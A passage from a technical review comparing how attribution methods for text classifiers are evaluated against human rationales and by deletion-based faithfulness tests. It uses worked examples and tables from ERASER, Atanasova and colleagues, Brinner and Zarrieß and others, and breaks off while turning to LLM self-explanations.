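Because any single K is arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues also remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and average the drops. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve and calculate it the same way for sufficiency. In an 835-token film review, the five steps remove about 8, 42, 84, 167 and 418 tokens.

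In a ten-word review, 1% and 5% are less than one token. If the software rounds up, the first three steps all remove only "delight", the fourth also removes "thin", and the fifth removes the top five words. If these removals leave probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.50, the five drops are 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.40. They average 0.29, and three of them depend on a single word. The fourth is small because "thin" counts against the film, so removing it raises the probability. The formula in the paper has six terms for the five steps. If the extra term stands for removing nothing, it adds zero to the sum, and the average becomes 0.24.

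Atanasova and colleagues mask 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the tokens in each text, starting with the highest-scoring ones. At each step, they measure how well the classifier still predicts the labels by calculating its F1 on the whole test set. The area under the curve of F1 against the percentage of tokens masked is the AUC-TP, where TP stands for threshold-performance.

Suppose that F1 starts at 0.90 and two attribution methods are used to choose which tokens to mask. With the first, masking the top 10% of tokens cuts F1 to 0.30, where it stays, and the area is 33 on a scale from 0 to 100. With the second, F1 stays at 0.90 until half the tokens are masked, then falls to 0.30 at the next step and stays there, and the area is 63. Lower is better because the first method found the important words sooner. The formula in the paper uses the *drop* in performance, which would make higher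 better, but lower is better in the results, which fit the area under the remaining performance.

A fall in confidence affects the AUC-TP only if it changes a predicted label. In the example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.55 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.35, but the classifier still predicts "positive", so F1 stays the same.

Other researchers have kept the names of these tests and changed the settings:

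| Study | Share of tokens removed | How | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | deleted | probability of the predicted class |
| Atanasova and colleagues | 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 | masked | F1 on the test set |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 10 to 100%, in steps of 10, after dropping negative scores | deleted | probability of a class the user selects |
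| Brinner and Zarrieß | 5 to 95%, in steps of 5 | replaced with padding tokens | probability of the correct class |

Three of these four studies report a "comprehensiveness", but the numbers are not comparable between them, even for the same classifier and dataset.

### Signed or absolute scores

The ranking in the example ignored signs. If "thin" has a score of −0.6 and the others are positive, ranking by signed score moves "thin" to last place and the marked words to ranks 1, 2, 5 and 6. Average precision rises from 0.68 to (1 + 1 + 3/5 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.82. Token F1 stays at 0.5, because "plot", which is also unmarked, replaces "thin" in the top four.

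The signed ranking scores higher because the human annotations leave out evidence against the label. Methods that take the norm of a gradient produce unsigned scores, so they can't gain this advantage.

The sign of a token's score also matters in faithfulness tests. Attanasio and colleagues ignore all tokens with negative scores when choosing which to remove. In their library's demonstration on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", one version of integrated gradients gave every token a negative score. This left no tokens to remove, and the library reported a comprehensiveness of 0.00 and a sufficiency of 1.00. The sufficiency value is presumably a default for empty explanations, because the classifier's probability for "positive" was 0.92 and could not have dropped by 1.00.

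The library's third faithfulness measure leaves out one token at a time and uses Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking of the resulting drops with the ranking of the attribution scores. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The same explanation scored 0.52, the best of the six in the demonstration. Occlusion by deletion would score 1 on this measure because its attribution scores are those drops.

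### Putting word pieces back together

Many models split rare words into pieces, but people mark whole words. Attanasio and colleagues treat every piece of a marked word as marked. Other researchers combine the pieces' scores into one score per word by taking their sum, average or maximum.

Suppose the model splits "delight" into two pieces with scores of 0.55 and 0.35, and the other scores are the magnitudes in the table:

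| Treatment | Score of "delight" | Average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the pieces | 0.90 | 0.68 | hit |
| Average the pieces | 0.45 | 0.56 | miss |
| Take the largest | 0.55 | 0.56 | miss |
| Leave them separate | 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.59 | miss |

Adding the scores of a word's pieces favours words that the model splits into many pieces. Averaging the scores can hide a strong score on one piece behind weak scores on the others. Neither method is clearly right, so a study should state which it used.

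### From a gradient to one number

Besides the L2 norm, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists the average and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) as ways to reduce a token's gradient to one score. For gradient times input, some studies average the products of gradient and embedding entries instead of summing them. This doesn't change the tokens' ranking, because it divides every token's sum by the same number.

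Taking the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum can reverse the ranking. For example, if the products are 3 and −3 for one token and 1 and 1 for another, the second token ranks first by sum (2 versus 0), but the first token ranks first by norm (4.2 versus 1.4).

How an attribution method's values for each word are combined into one score can greatly affect its measured faithfulness. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested faithfulness without deleting words. They ran multilingual classifiers on English sentences and their translations, matched the words, and correlated the scores in the two languages. They argued that a faithful method should credit corresponding words. For gradient times input, the correlation was 0.72 when the values were combined with the L2 norm and 0.06 when they were averaged.

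Summing the entries sometimes works better than taking the norm. For integrated gradients on film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß found a comprehensiveness of 0.53 with the sum and 0.27 with the norm. In Zaman and Belinkov's test, however, the norm was better, including for integrated gradients. This may be because norms are large for the same content words in both languages, whether or not those words support the prediction.

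### The correct class or the predicted one

An attribution method explains the score of one class, and the researcher chooses which. For their agreement score, Atanasova and colleagues explain the gold class, the class the dataset labels as correct. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) also explains the gold class, using the gradient of its raw score. DeYoung and colleagues use the predicted class in their deletion tests.

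Explaining the gold class and explaining the predicted class give the same result when the classifier is right. Suppose, though, that a classifier gives the words in the example review the same signed scores as before but gets the review wrong because of a strong bias towards "negative". Explaining the gold class still gives an average precision of 0.82. If the scores for "negative" are the same numbers with opposite signs, explaining the predicted class ranks "thin" first and "delight" last, and average precision falls to 0.32.

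The explanation of what the classifier decided scores lower, but it is more useful for understanding the error. The other explanation scores higher because it shows what would have supported the right answer, which is closer to what the annotators marked. Such errors were common in some of the 2020 experiments. On film reviews, Atanasova and colleagues' LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, reached an F1 of only 0.57.

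Zaman and Belinkov compared the score of the top prediction with the loss on the correct label, which measures how far the classifier is from the right answer. For gradient times input with the L2 norm, the correlation between languages barely changed, from 0.720 to 0.721. For integrated gradients with averaged entries, it rose from 0.19 to 0.24.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) says one reason to explain probabilities rather than raw scores is that probabilities contain information about a class's importance relative to the others. It adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet measured the effect of this choice.

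### How many tokens to keep

The example has four marked words, so K = 4 seems natural. Other values of K give quite different results for the same ranking:

| K | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

At K = 6, the explanation contains "a delight", half of the marked phrase. Its IOU is exactly 0.5, but a match requires an IOU above 0.5, so IOU F1 is 0. Adding one more word completes the phrase and raises IOU F1 to 0.5.

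DeYoung and colleagues set K to the average number of tokens that people marked in each dataset. This is reasonable for an agreement score, but they use the same K for comprehensiveness and sufficiency when they remove words only once. Human annotation therefore determines how many words these faithfulness tests remove, though not which ones.

Brinner and Zarrieß report that the marks in the Movie Reviews test set cover 7.2% of words in the original annotation and 31.4% in the fuller one. For an 835-word review, K would be about 60 with the original marks and 262 with the fuller ones. Removing 262 words will usually lower the probability more than removing 60, so comprehensiveness would rise even though the classifier and the attribution method are the same. The average over fixed percentages avoids this problem.

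Brinner and Zarrieß let the number of words in the explanation vary from review to review. They fitted a small regression model that predicts the share of words to keep from the share whose attribution scores exceed a threshold. They trained it on the human marks for the other reviews, so their token F1 and IOU F1 depend on human rationales both for the correct answers and for the length of the explanation. Zaman and Belinkov note that K is hard to choose for a dataset without human rationales.

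### What a random ranking would score

The chance level of an agreement score rises with the share of marked tokens. In the pointing game it equals that share, so a random ranking scores a hit 40% of the time in the example. If K equals the number of marked tokens, the expected token F1 is also 0.4. The chance level of IOU F1 has no equally simple formula, but it is close to zero for long passages because randomly chosen tokens rarely form unbroken runs.

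For average precision, chance is somewhat higher than the marked share. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derived the exact value for recommender systems, where the problem is the same. For a complete ranking of N tokens, m of them marked, their formula becomes

expected AP = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m)/(N − 1) × H_N/N

with H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The value exceeds m/N because average precision looks only at ranks that hold a marked token, and that token counts towards its own precision. The effect is large in short texts. With N = 10 and m = 4, the formula gives 0.53.

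The 0.68 in the example is therefore less impressive than it looks. Four marked words can occupy the ten ranks in 210 ways, and 38 of these (18%) give an average precision at least as high. Only 11 (5%) reach the signed ranking's 0.82, so that score is harder to reach by chance. Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance, which measures how much the scores of random rankings scatter around the expected value. Averaging over many texts reduces this scatter but does not change the expected value.

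For the three datasets of Atanasova and colleagues, the formula comes close to the scores they measured with random rankings:

| Dataset | Share marked | Formula, at average text length | Measured with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 7% | 0.07 | 0.079 |
| e-SNLI | 19% | 0.28 | 0.297 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | 49% | 0.56 | 0.573 |

The measured values are slightly higher, probably because the texts vary in length and in their share of marked tokens.

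To compare scores across datasets, one can subtract chance and divide by the most that a method could gain over it:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The adjusted score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Adjusting the example's average precision gives 0.33 without signs and 0.61 with them. A mean average precision of 0.60 would give an adjusted score of 0.06 on the tweets, hardly better than chance, but 0.57 on the film reviews. Studies should still report the raw score and the chance level next to the adjusted score, so readers can check the calculation.

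Measuring the chance level is safer than relying on the formula. DeYoung and colleagues ran random scores through their evaluation ten times and averaged the results. For film reviews they got an AUPRC of 0.259, more than three times Atanasova and colleagues' 0.079, most likely because DeYoung's test reviews are marked more fully. For the multiple-choice questions in CoS-E, random scores reached 0.594, although people marked only about 27% of the tokens. The formula gives roughly 0.35 for texts of that length, so something in the data or scoring that the formula doesn't account for must have raised the value.

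Deletion tests need a random baseline too, since removing any words can change a classifier's output. This baseline depends on the classifier and the texts, so it can't be calculated from the marked share. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that random rankings scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency.

Atanasova and colleagues add another baseline for agreement by applying each attribution method to untrained networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, the gradient norm of an untrained LSTM had a mean average precision of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for random scores and 0.50 for the trained network. The untrained network therefore had more than half of the trained network's lead over random scores.

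## Which methods agree best with human rationales?

No attribution method leads in every published comparison. Gradient norms did best in the broadest comparison from 2020, while attention and LIME led on different datasets in another 2020 comparison. In more recent studies of film reviews, Shapley values or a newer method ranked first. These studies differ in their classifiers, tasks, human marks, and ways of turning each method's output into scores.

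### The ERASER baselines of 2020

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and explained it with attention weights, simple gradients and LIME. For five of the seven datasets, they fed BERT's output into an LSTM with a single attention layer on top, and took the attention weights from that layer. In FEVER, the classifier decides whether a text supports or refutes a claim, and in MultiRC, whether an answer to a reading question is correct. Each cell below gives AUPRC, then comprehensiveness.

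| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
| FEVER | 0.235 / 0.037 | 0.232 / 0.059 | 0.291 / 0.212 | 0.244 / 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.186 / 0.029 |

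On film reviews, attention matched the human marks best and LIME hardly beat random scores, but removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence most. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention may give plausible explanations that are not faithful. The pattern was the same on MultiRC and CoS-E, but on e-SNLI and FEVER LIME did best on both measures.

On CoS-E, LIME's agreement with human rationales is below chance, although its comprehensiveness is three times the random value. The classifier answered only 48.7% of these multiple-choice questions correctly. LIME may have correctly identified words that led the classifier to wrong answers, and annotators had no reason to mark those words.

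The other two datasets have texts of several thousand tokens, too long for BERT, so the researchers used an LSTM with older word embeddings. Attention seems to do very well here, with an AUPRC of 0.506 on articles about clinical trials (0.014 for random scores) and 0.525 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (0.074 for random scores). But its comprehensiveness is only −0.002 and 0.010, which means that removing the top words barely changed the model's predictions.

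The high AUPRC values may be an artefact. If a method gives every token the same score, the precision-recall curve has two points, one at recall 0 and precision 1, and one at recall 1 and precision equal to the share of tokens that humans marked. The area under a straight line between them is (1 + marked share)/2. With a share of 0.014 this is 0.507, almost exactly the reported value. For the Wikipedia questions it is about 0.54, also close to the reported value. Attention spread over thousands of tokens could easily produce many near-zero weights that become equal after rounding. Without these two datasets, attention leads on three of the remaining five and LIME on two.

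### Five properties, three datasets, three architectures

Also in 2020, Atanasova and colleagues tested more methods on more kinds of classifier. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and a BERT model on e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction, each five times from different random seeds, and averaged the results. They compared Shapley sampling, LIME, occlusion, the gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. For the last three, they reduced each token's values to one score in two ways, by averaging them and by taking their L2 norm, which made nine variants.

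They measured five properties of each variant. Two are agreement with human rationales, scored by mean average precision, and faithfulness, scored by the AUC-TP masking test. The other three need no human marks:

- Confidence indication is how well the explanation predicts the classifier's confidence. The researchers computed the scores for every class, took the differences between the predicted class and the others, and trained a logistic regression to predict the confidence from them. A smaller error is better.
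- Rationale consistency compares two copies of a classifier on the same text. If their internal activations are similar, their explanations should be similar too. The score is the rank correlation between the two kinds of difference.
- Dataset consistency applies the same idea to two texts and one classifier.

Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion did best on confidence indication, which is unsurprising because all three change the input and record how the output changes. In a version of the test with extra low-confidence examples, the average error for BERT on e-SNLI was 0.158 with Shapley sampling, 0.259 with the gradient norm and 0.276 with random scores. No method was best throughout on rationale consistency, although occlusion was best for the LSTM on all three datasets. Dataset consistency was low to moderate, with LIME and the gradient methods showing some correlation.

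The next table shows agreement with human marks. Each cell lists BERT, CNN and LSTM in that order, and higher is better.

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 / 0.471 / 0.396 | 0.168 / 0.119 / 0.086 | 0.716 / 0.789 / 0.605 |
| LIME | 0.465 / 0.466 / 0.429 | 0.127 / 0.125 / 0.089 | 0.745 / 0.737 / 0.638 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 / 0.487 / 0.358 | 0.091 / 0.090 / 0.086 | 0.710 / 0.760 / 0.694 |
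| Gradient, averaged | 0.614 / 0.600 / 0.502 | 0.187 / 0.114 / 0.108 | 0.725 / 0.816 / 0.710 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.356 / 0.435 / 0.364 | 0.118 / 0.121 / 0.098 | 0.620 / 0.736 / 0.570 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.624 / 0.580 / 0.511 | 0.193 / 0.113 / 0.110 | 0.774 / 0.774 / 0.697 |

Gradient times input with the norm has the highest agreement for BERT on all three datasets. It beats Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and architecture. The exceptions are the CNN on film reviews, where all methods are close to chance, and the CNN on tweets.

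Averaging instead of taking the norm lowers the agreement of gradient times input in eight of nine cases. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between tokens. But averaging did not hurt the plain gradient, so the sign of the values probably matters more. Guided backpropagation changes gradients only at ReLU units, which BERT does not use, so for BERT it should give the same values as the plain gradient. Both score 0.615 on e-SNLI with the norm, but with averaging the plain gradient scores 0.614 and guided backpropagation 0.340. The most likely reason is that the software dropped the signs of the plain gradient before averaging, so positive and negative values could not cancel out.

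On tweets, the CNN's gradient agreed better with people than BERT's best variant did (0.816 against 0.774), which contradicts the paper's claim that the CNN and LSTM always agree less with people than BERT does. More accurate classifiers did not always agree better with people. On e-SNLI, the LSTM had a slightly higher F1 than the CNN (0.793 against 0.768) but lower agreement with people for every gradient variant in the table.

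On film reviews, the LSTM's agreement with human rationales has little to do with what the model learned. Its gradient scored 0.108 after training and 0.106 with random weights. BERT's gradient scored 0.187 after training and 0.079 with random weights, and random attribution scores also got 0.079. Compared only with random scores, the LSTM's explanations would have looked like a small success.

### High on one measure, low on the other

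The masking test gives the following AUC-TP values, again for BERT, CNN and LSTM. Lower is better.

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 / 51.8 / 51.1 | 65.8 / 59.7 / 44.1 | 53.0 / 64.7 / 54.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 / 56.2 / 51.9 | 59.0 / 59.1 / 44.4 | 42.2 / 65.8 / 55.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 / 54.3 / 54.7 | 69.0 / 59.9 / 45.0 | 52.2 / 61.2 / 48.7 |
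| Gradient, averaged | 38.0 / 34.3 / 38.3 | 49.3 / 49.6 / 36.0 | 39.2 / 35.7 / 37.2 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 57.0 / 47.1 / 49.5 | 64.5 / 62.1 / 43.6 | 55.5 / 64.5 / 48.7 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 37.1 / 31.6 / 38.0 | 50.2 / 49.2 / 36.0 | 37.0 / 35.9 / 36.8 |

The plain gradient beats Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion in all nine combinations. It also needs far less computation. For BERT on film reviews, Shapley sampling took about 4,500 times as many operations as the gradient.

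Some of these numbers should be read with caution. The paper gives one random baseline per dataset for all three architectures, although the result of random masking depends on the classifier. On film reviews, the LSTM's F1 was only 0.57 before any masking. This keeps the area small whatever the attribution method, which could explain why the LSTM seems to beat the baseline easily. For BERT on e-SNLI, the value for Shapley sampling is identical to the random baseline, including the standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.

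Atanasova and colleagues conclude that models with high faithfulness scores do not necessarily agree closely with human rationales, and vice versa. On e-SNLI, for example, gradient times input with the norm gets a better masking score for the CNN than for BERT (31.6 against 37.1, where lower is better) but lower agreement (0.580 against 0.624).

The same mismatch occurs between methods on a single classifier. For the CNN on tweets, Shapley sampling had an agreement of 0.789, well above chance, but masking its top words hurt the classifier less than masking random words. Guided backpropagation with averaging had an agreement of 0.501, below chance, but its AUC-TP of 44.9 was clearly better than the random baseline.

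Still, the two measures often favour the same methods. For BERT on e-SNLI, the rank correlation between them across all nine variants is 0.76. Much of that correlation comes from a group of almost identical gradient variants at the top, so it is weaker evidence than the same correlation across nine independent methods would be.

On film reviews, BERT's gradient matches the human marks more than twice as well as random scores do, but masking the words it ranks highest hurts the classifier no more than masking random words. BERT's masking scores have standard deviations of 6 to 14 points across random seeds, and the test set has only 199 reviews, so the experiment can neither confirm nor rule out a moderate difference in faithfulness.

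### Optimising a mask for film reviews

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) developed a method that searches directly for the words a BERT classifier needs. MaRC, short for Mask-based Rationale Creation, gives each word t a mask value λ_t between 0 and 1 and blends the word's embedding e_t with that of a padding token, b:

masked embedding = λ_t e_t + (1 − λ_t) b

An optimiser adjusts the mask values over hundreds of steps to make the masked text score high for the chosen class and the opposite text, which uses 1 − λ_t in place of λ_t, score low. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another gives neighbouring words similar values, so the method tends to select phrases. Explaining one review takes two to three minutes on modern hardware.

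Brinner and Zarrieß compared the method with six others on the fuller marks for Movie Reviews. These are selected results:

| Method | Average precision | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion, five tokens at a time | 0.448 | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.415 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.439 | 0.428 | 0.079 | 0.728 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.040 | 0.292 |
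| Gradient, norm | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.040 | 0.287 |
| Integrated gradients, sum | 0.381 | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.380 | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.496 |

MaRC leads on all three agreement measures, and by a fair margin on IOU F1. Its lead is largely because it tends to select phrases, as people do when they mark reviews. Without the smoothness penalty, its IOU F1 fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while its comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535. The penalty made explanations more like human marks but didn't make them more faithful, as measured by comprehensiveness.

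The token F1 scores can hardly show that any of these methods is useful. If every review had the average marked share of 31.4%, highlighting the entire review would give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.48, which is higher than any method in the table. The actual F1 from highlighting everything is probably a little lower because the marked share varies between reviews. Average precision is more informative. Random scores would get roughly 0.26 to 0.31, judging by DeYoung and colleagues' baseline and the marked share, and all the methods in the table are above that.

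In the deletion test, Shapley sampling lowers the classifier's confidence far more than MaRC does. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising, because Shapley sampling works much like that test in reverse.

### A toolkit with a leaderboard

Software toolkits let researchers run many methods with the same settings. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes eight methods, three datasets with human-marked evidence, and measures of agreement, faithfulness and complexity (how many words share the importance). It uses the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency because earlier work found that removing words completely was inaccurate.

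Their case study uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on Movie Reviews. SHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, has the highest AUPRC at 0.290, while the other seven methods score between 0.245 and 0.256. SHAP also has the highest token F1 (0.316, versus at most 0.297 for the others) and IOU F1 (0.206, versus at most 0.188).

The results table has no random baseline. In ERASER's evaluation of the same dataset, random scores reached 0.259. If the marks and scoring were comparable, seven of the eight methods here would be no better than chance, and the differences between them would not show which agrees better with human rationales.

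Dhaini and colleagues' conclusion that DeepLIFT has the highest overall faithfulness, particularly on the soft measures, is also hard to reconcile with their table. DeepLIFT ranks seventh of eight on soft comprehensiveness and sixth on soft sufficiency, while the plain gradient ranks first on both. DeepLIFT leads on only one of the four faithfulness measures, the one based on how quickly performance falls as the top tokens are dropped.

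### Pairs of words and pairs of phrases

Scores for single words are a poor fit for tasks that compare two texts. In the e-SNLI pair about an adult with a stick, the contradiction is between "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs. The comparison uses BERT and BART, another pre-trained model of the same generation, on FEVER and on SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs.

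To find phrase pairs, the researchers first scored every pair of tokens with one token from each text, using Shapley values, attention or a relative of integrated gradients. A clustering algorithm then grouped strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group became phrases. Each phrase pair's score is based on the scores of the token pairs inside it. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave all three kinds of explanation the same number of tokens.

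The next table shows average precision for individual tokens, in percent. Phrase pairs are split into their tokens, and each cell gives the best score among the three techniques.

| Classifier and dataset | Single tokens | Random tokens | Phrase pairs | Random phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 77.6 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| BART, SNLI | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 61.1 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
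| BART, FEVER | 59.4 | 60.9 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

Across all three techniques, single-token explanations score below their random baseline in 10 of 12 cases. The two exceptions are attention on SNLI, with both classifiers. Phrase pairs beat their own random baseline in 7 of 12 cases.

Sun and colleagues attribute the better agreement of phrase pairs to their greater coherence. On FEVER, however, much of the advantage comes from the shape of the explanation rather than from attribution. For BART, the best phrase pairs score 10.8 points higher than the best single tokens, but random phrase pairs already score 8.6 points higher than random tokens. For BART on SNLI, by contrast, phrase pairs show a real gain, scoring almost 13 points above their random baseline.

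Pairing the right phrases is harder than finding the right words. When the researchers scored whole pairs, the best phrase pairs for BERT reached 57.4 on SNLI, compared with 33.8 for random pairs. On FEVER, the figures were 28.1 and 19.3.

Phrase pairs also never had the highest comprehensiveness in the study's 12 comparisons. Single tokens had the highest in seven and token pairs in five. A phrase includes words that make it readable but don't affect the prediction, and these use up part of the token allowance. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints the study, so its numbers don't independently confirm the results.

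### Which rankings hold, and which reverse

Four of these studies tested BERT-type classifiers on film reviews. The table gives their AUPRC or average precision. Where a study reports several versions of the gradient, the table uses the norm.

| Study | Gradient | Shapley | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.385 | – | 0.280 | – | 0.259 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.127 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
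| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.392 | 0.439 | 0.380 | 0.448 | – |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 0.256 | 0.290 | 0.249 | – | – |

The gradient agrees with human rationales better than LIME does in all four comparisons, though only barely in the two from 2025. Shapley values do worse than the gradient in 2020 and better in 2025. Occlusion goes from nearly random to the best of the four methods.

A difference in implementation probably explains much of occlusion's improvement. Removing one token from an 835-token review rarely changes the output much, so the scores are mostly noise. Brinner and Zarrieß's five-token masks have a larger effect and give neighbouring words similar scores. Their fuller human marks also contain longer passages, which favours methods that highlight long runs of words. Nobody can separate the two effects using the published numbers, but scoring the same explanations against both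 sets of marks would separate them.

LIME is sensitive to the number of samples. Brinner and Zarrieß ran the classifier 50 times per review, while Poerner and colleagues used 3,000 samples. With 50, LIME had to estimate hundreds of word weights from very few observations, so a low score for LIME on long texts may reflect too little sampling.

On e-SNLI, the two studies from 2020 reverse the order of LIME and the gradient. Adjusting for chance, so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect, shows where the difference lies:

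| Study | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.24 |

LIME does equally well in both studies, and only the gradient's results differ. This may be because the classifiers differ, since DeYoung and colleagues put an LSTM on top of BERT. But the way each study reduces a token's gradient to one number could explain the difference by itself. In Atanasova and colleagues' results, gradient times input has an adjusted score of 0.47 with the norm and 0.08 with averaging, on the same classifier and texts.

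One of the more stable findings for gradient times input is that the norm does better than signed averages or sums. It did so in eight of nine cases in 2020, and again in Brinner and Zarrieß's study, where the norm scored 0.396 and the sum 0.340. This is not true of every gradient method. In the same study, integrated gradients did slightly better with the sum (0.381) than with the norm (0.369).

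Adjusting for chance removes some of the differences between datasets. For BERT, gradient times input with the norm scores 0.774 on tweets, 0.624 on e-SNLI and 0.193 on film reviews. After the adjustment, tweets and e-SNLI both score 0.47, so the larger share of marked words in tweets explains the whole gap between them. Film reviews remain far behind at 0.12. Their length may make them harder to explain, but the original marks are also incomplete, which lowers the scores.

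Rankings by faithfulness are no more stable than rankings by agreement. LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on six of ERASER's seven datasets, but the gradient does better than LIME in all nine of Atanasova and colleagues' masking tests. On film reviews, Shapley sampling does worse than random masking in a 2020 test on BERT but has by far the highest comprehensiveness in a 2025 test. The 2020 test counts changed labels and the 2025 test measures lost confidence, so the same explanations can do well on one and badly on the other.

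## Does the comparison work for large language models?

Researchers had trained the classifiers in these comparisons for a single task, so each classifier had one output per label. A large language model (LLM) instead gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To use it as a classifier, researchers write a prompt that contains an instruction, the text and the permitted answers. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, for example, Brandl and Eberle asked LLMs whether a film review was (a) rather negative or (b) rather positive, and told them to begin their answer with the letter.

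### Which token, and which part of the prompt

An attribution method then has to explain the score of an answer token such as "b". Suppose that three words of the prompt contribute these amounts to the raw scores of the two letters:

| Word | To "b" (positive) | To "a" (negative) | To the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "letter", in the instruction | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "delight", in the review | 2 | −1 | 3 |
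| "thin", in the review | −1 | 1 | −2 |

An explanation of "b" alone ranks "letter" first. This is correct, since the model writes a letter because of the instruction, but it doesn't explain why the model chose positive over negative. For that, the researcher has to explain the difference between the two scores, and then "letter" gets no credit. With gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, the researcher can simply subtract one explanation from the other. The gradient norm has no sign, so the researcher has to subtract the scores before taking the gradient.

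A model may split an answer such as "contradiction" into several tokens. The researcher must then choose whether to explain only the first token or the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens.

Attribution methods also score the whole prompt, while annotators can mark only the text to be classified. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows a case in which Llama-2 wrongly answers "entailment" for a sentence pair. Gradient times input puts excessive weight on the word "entailment" in the instruction and very little on the two sentences. Brandl and Eberle found that the highest scores often fell on the special marker that opens every input, which the model needs for its internal processing.

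Researchers can discard the scores for words outside the text and rank only the words in it. The agreement score is then the same whether the text received 90% of the total credit or 5%, so a study should report that share as well. Solved examples in the prompt add to the problem, since their words can influence the answer and nobody has marked them. Brandl and Eberle's prompts contain no solved examples.

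### Asking the model for its evidence

Because an LLM writes text, researchers can also ask it to list the words that support its answer. They call this list a self-explanation or a prompted rationale. Asking for one is often the only practical option for proprietary models, because outsiders can't see the gradients or attention weights. Occlusion still works if the provider reveals the answer's probability, but it takes one query per word.

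A list of words has no scores, so researchers can't compute average precision and use token F1 or Cohen's kappa instead. Models also don't always follow the instructions. When asked for the evidence that a short biography describes a nurse, Mistral included the word "nurse", which does not appear in the printed text.

The wording of the request matters more than the format. Brandl and Eberle ask the model for words that "show evidence for" the label, which is nearly what annotators have to mark, rather than for the words it used. When Fayyaz and colleagues measure agreement, they tell the model the correct label before asking for the rationale. A model can do well on either request without any information about how it classifies texts, so high agreement may only show that it is a good annotator.

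### Prompted words against attribution scores

Fayyaz and colleagues tested three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and two proprietary ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. All five are old by 2026 standards. The datasets were e-SNLI, with 300 test pairs, and MedicalBios, which has 100 short biographies from five medical occupations, with the words that indicate the occupation marked. For the open models, they compared attention weights, the gradient and gradient times input with the words the model named in response to a long or a short prompt.

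The table shows token F1, in percent, against the human marks. Each explanation has as many words as people marked in that text, and each cell gives the score of the best method of its kind.

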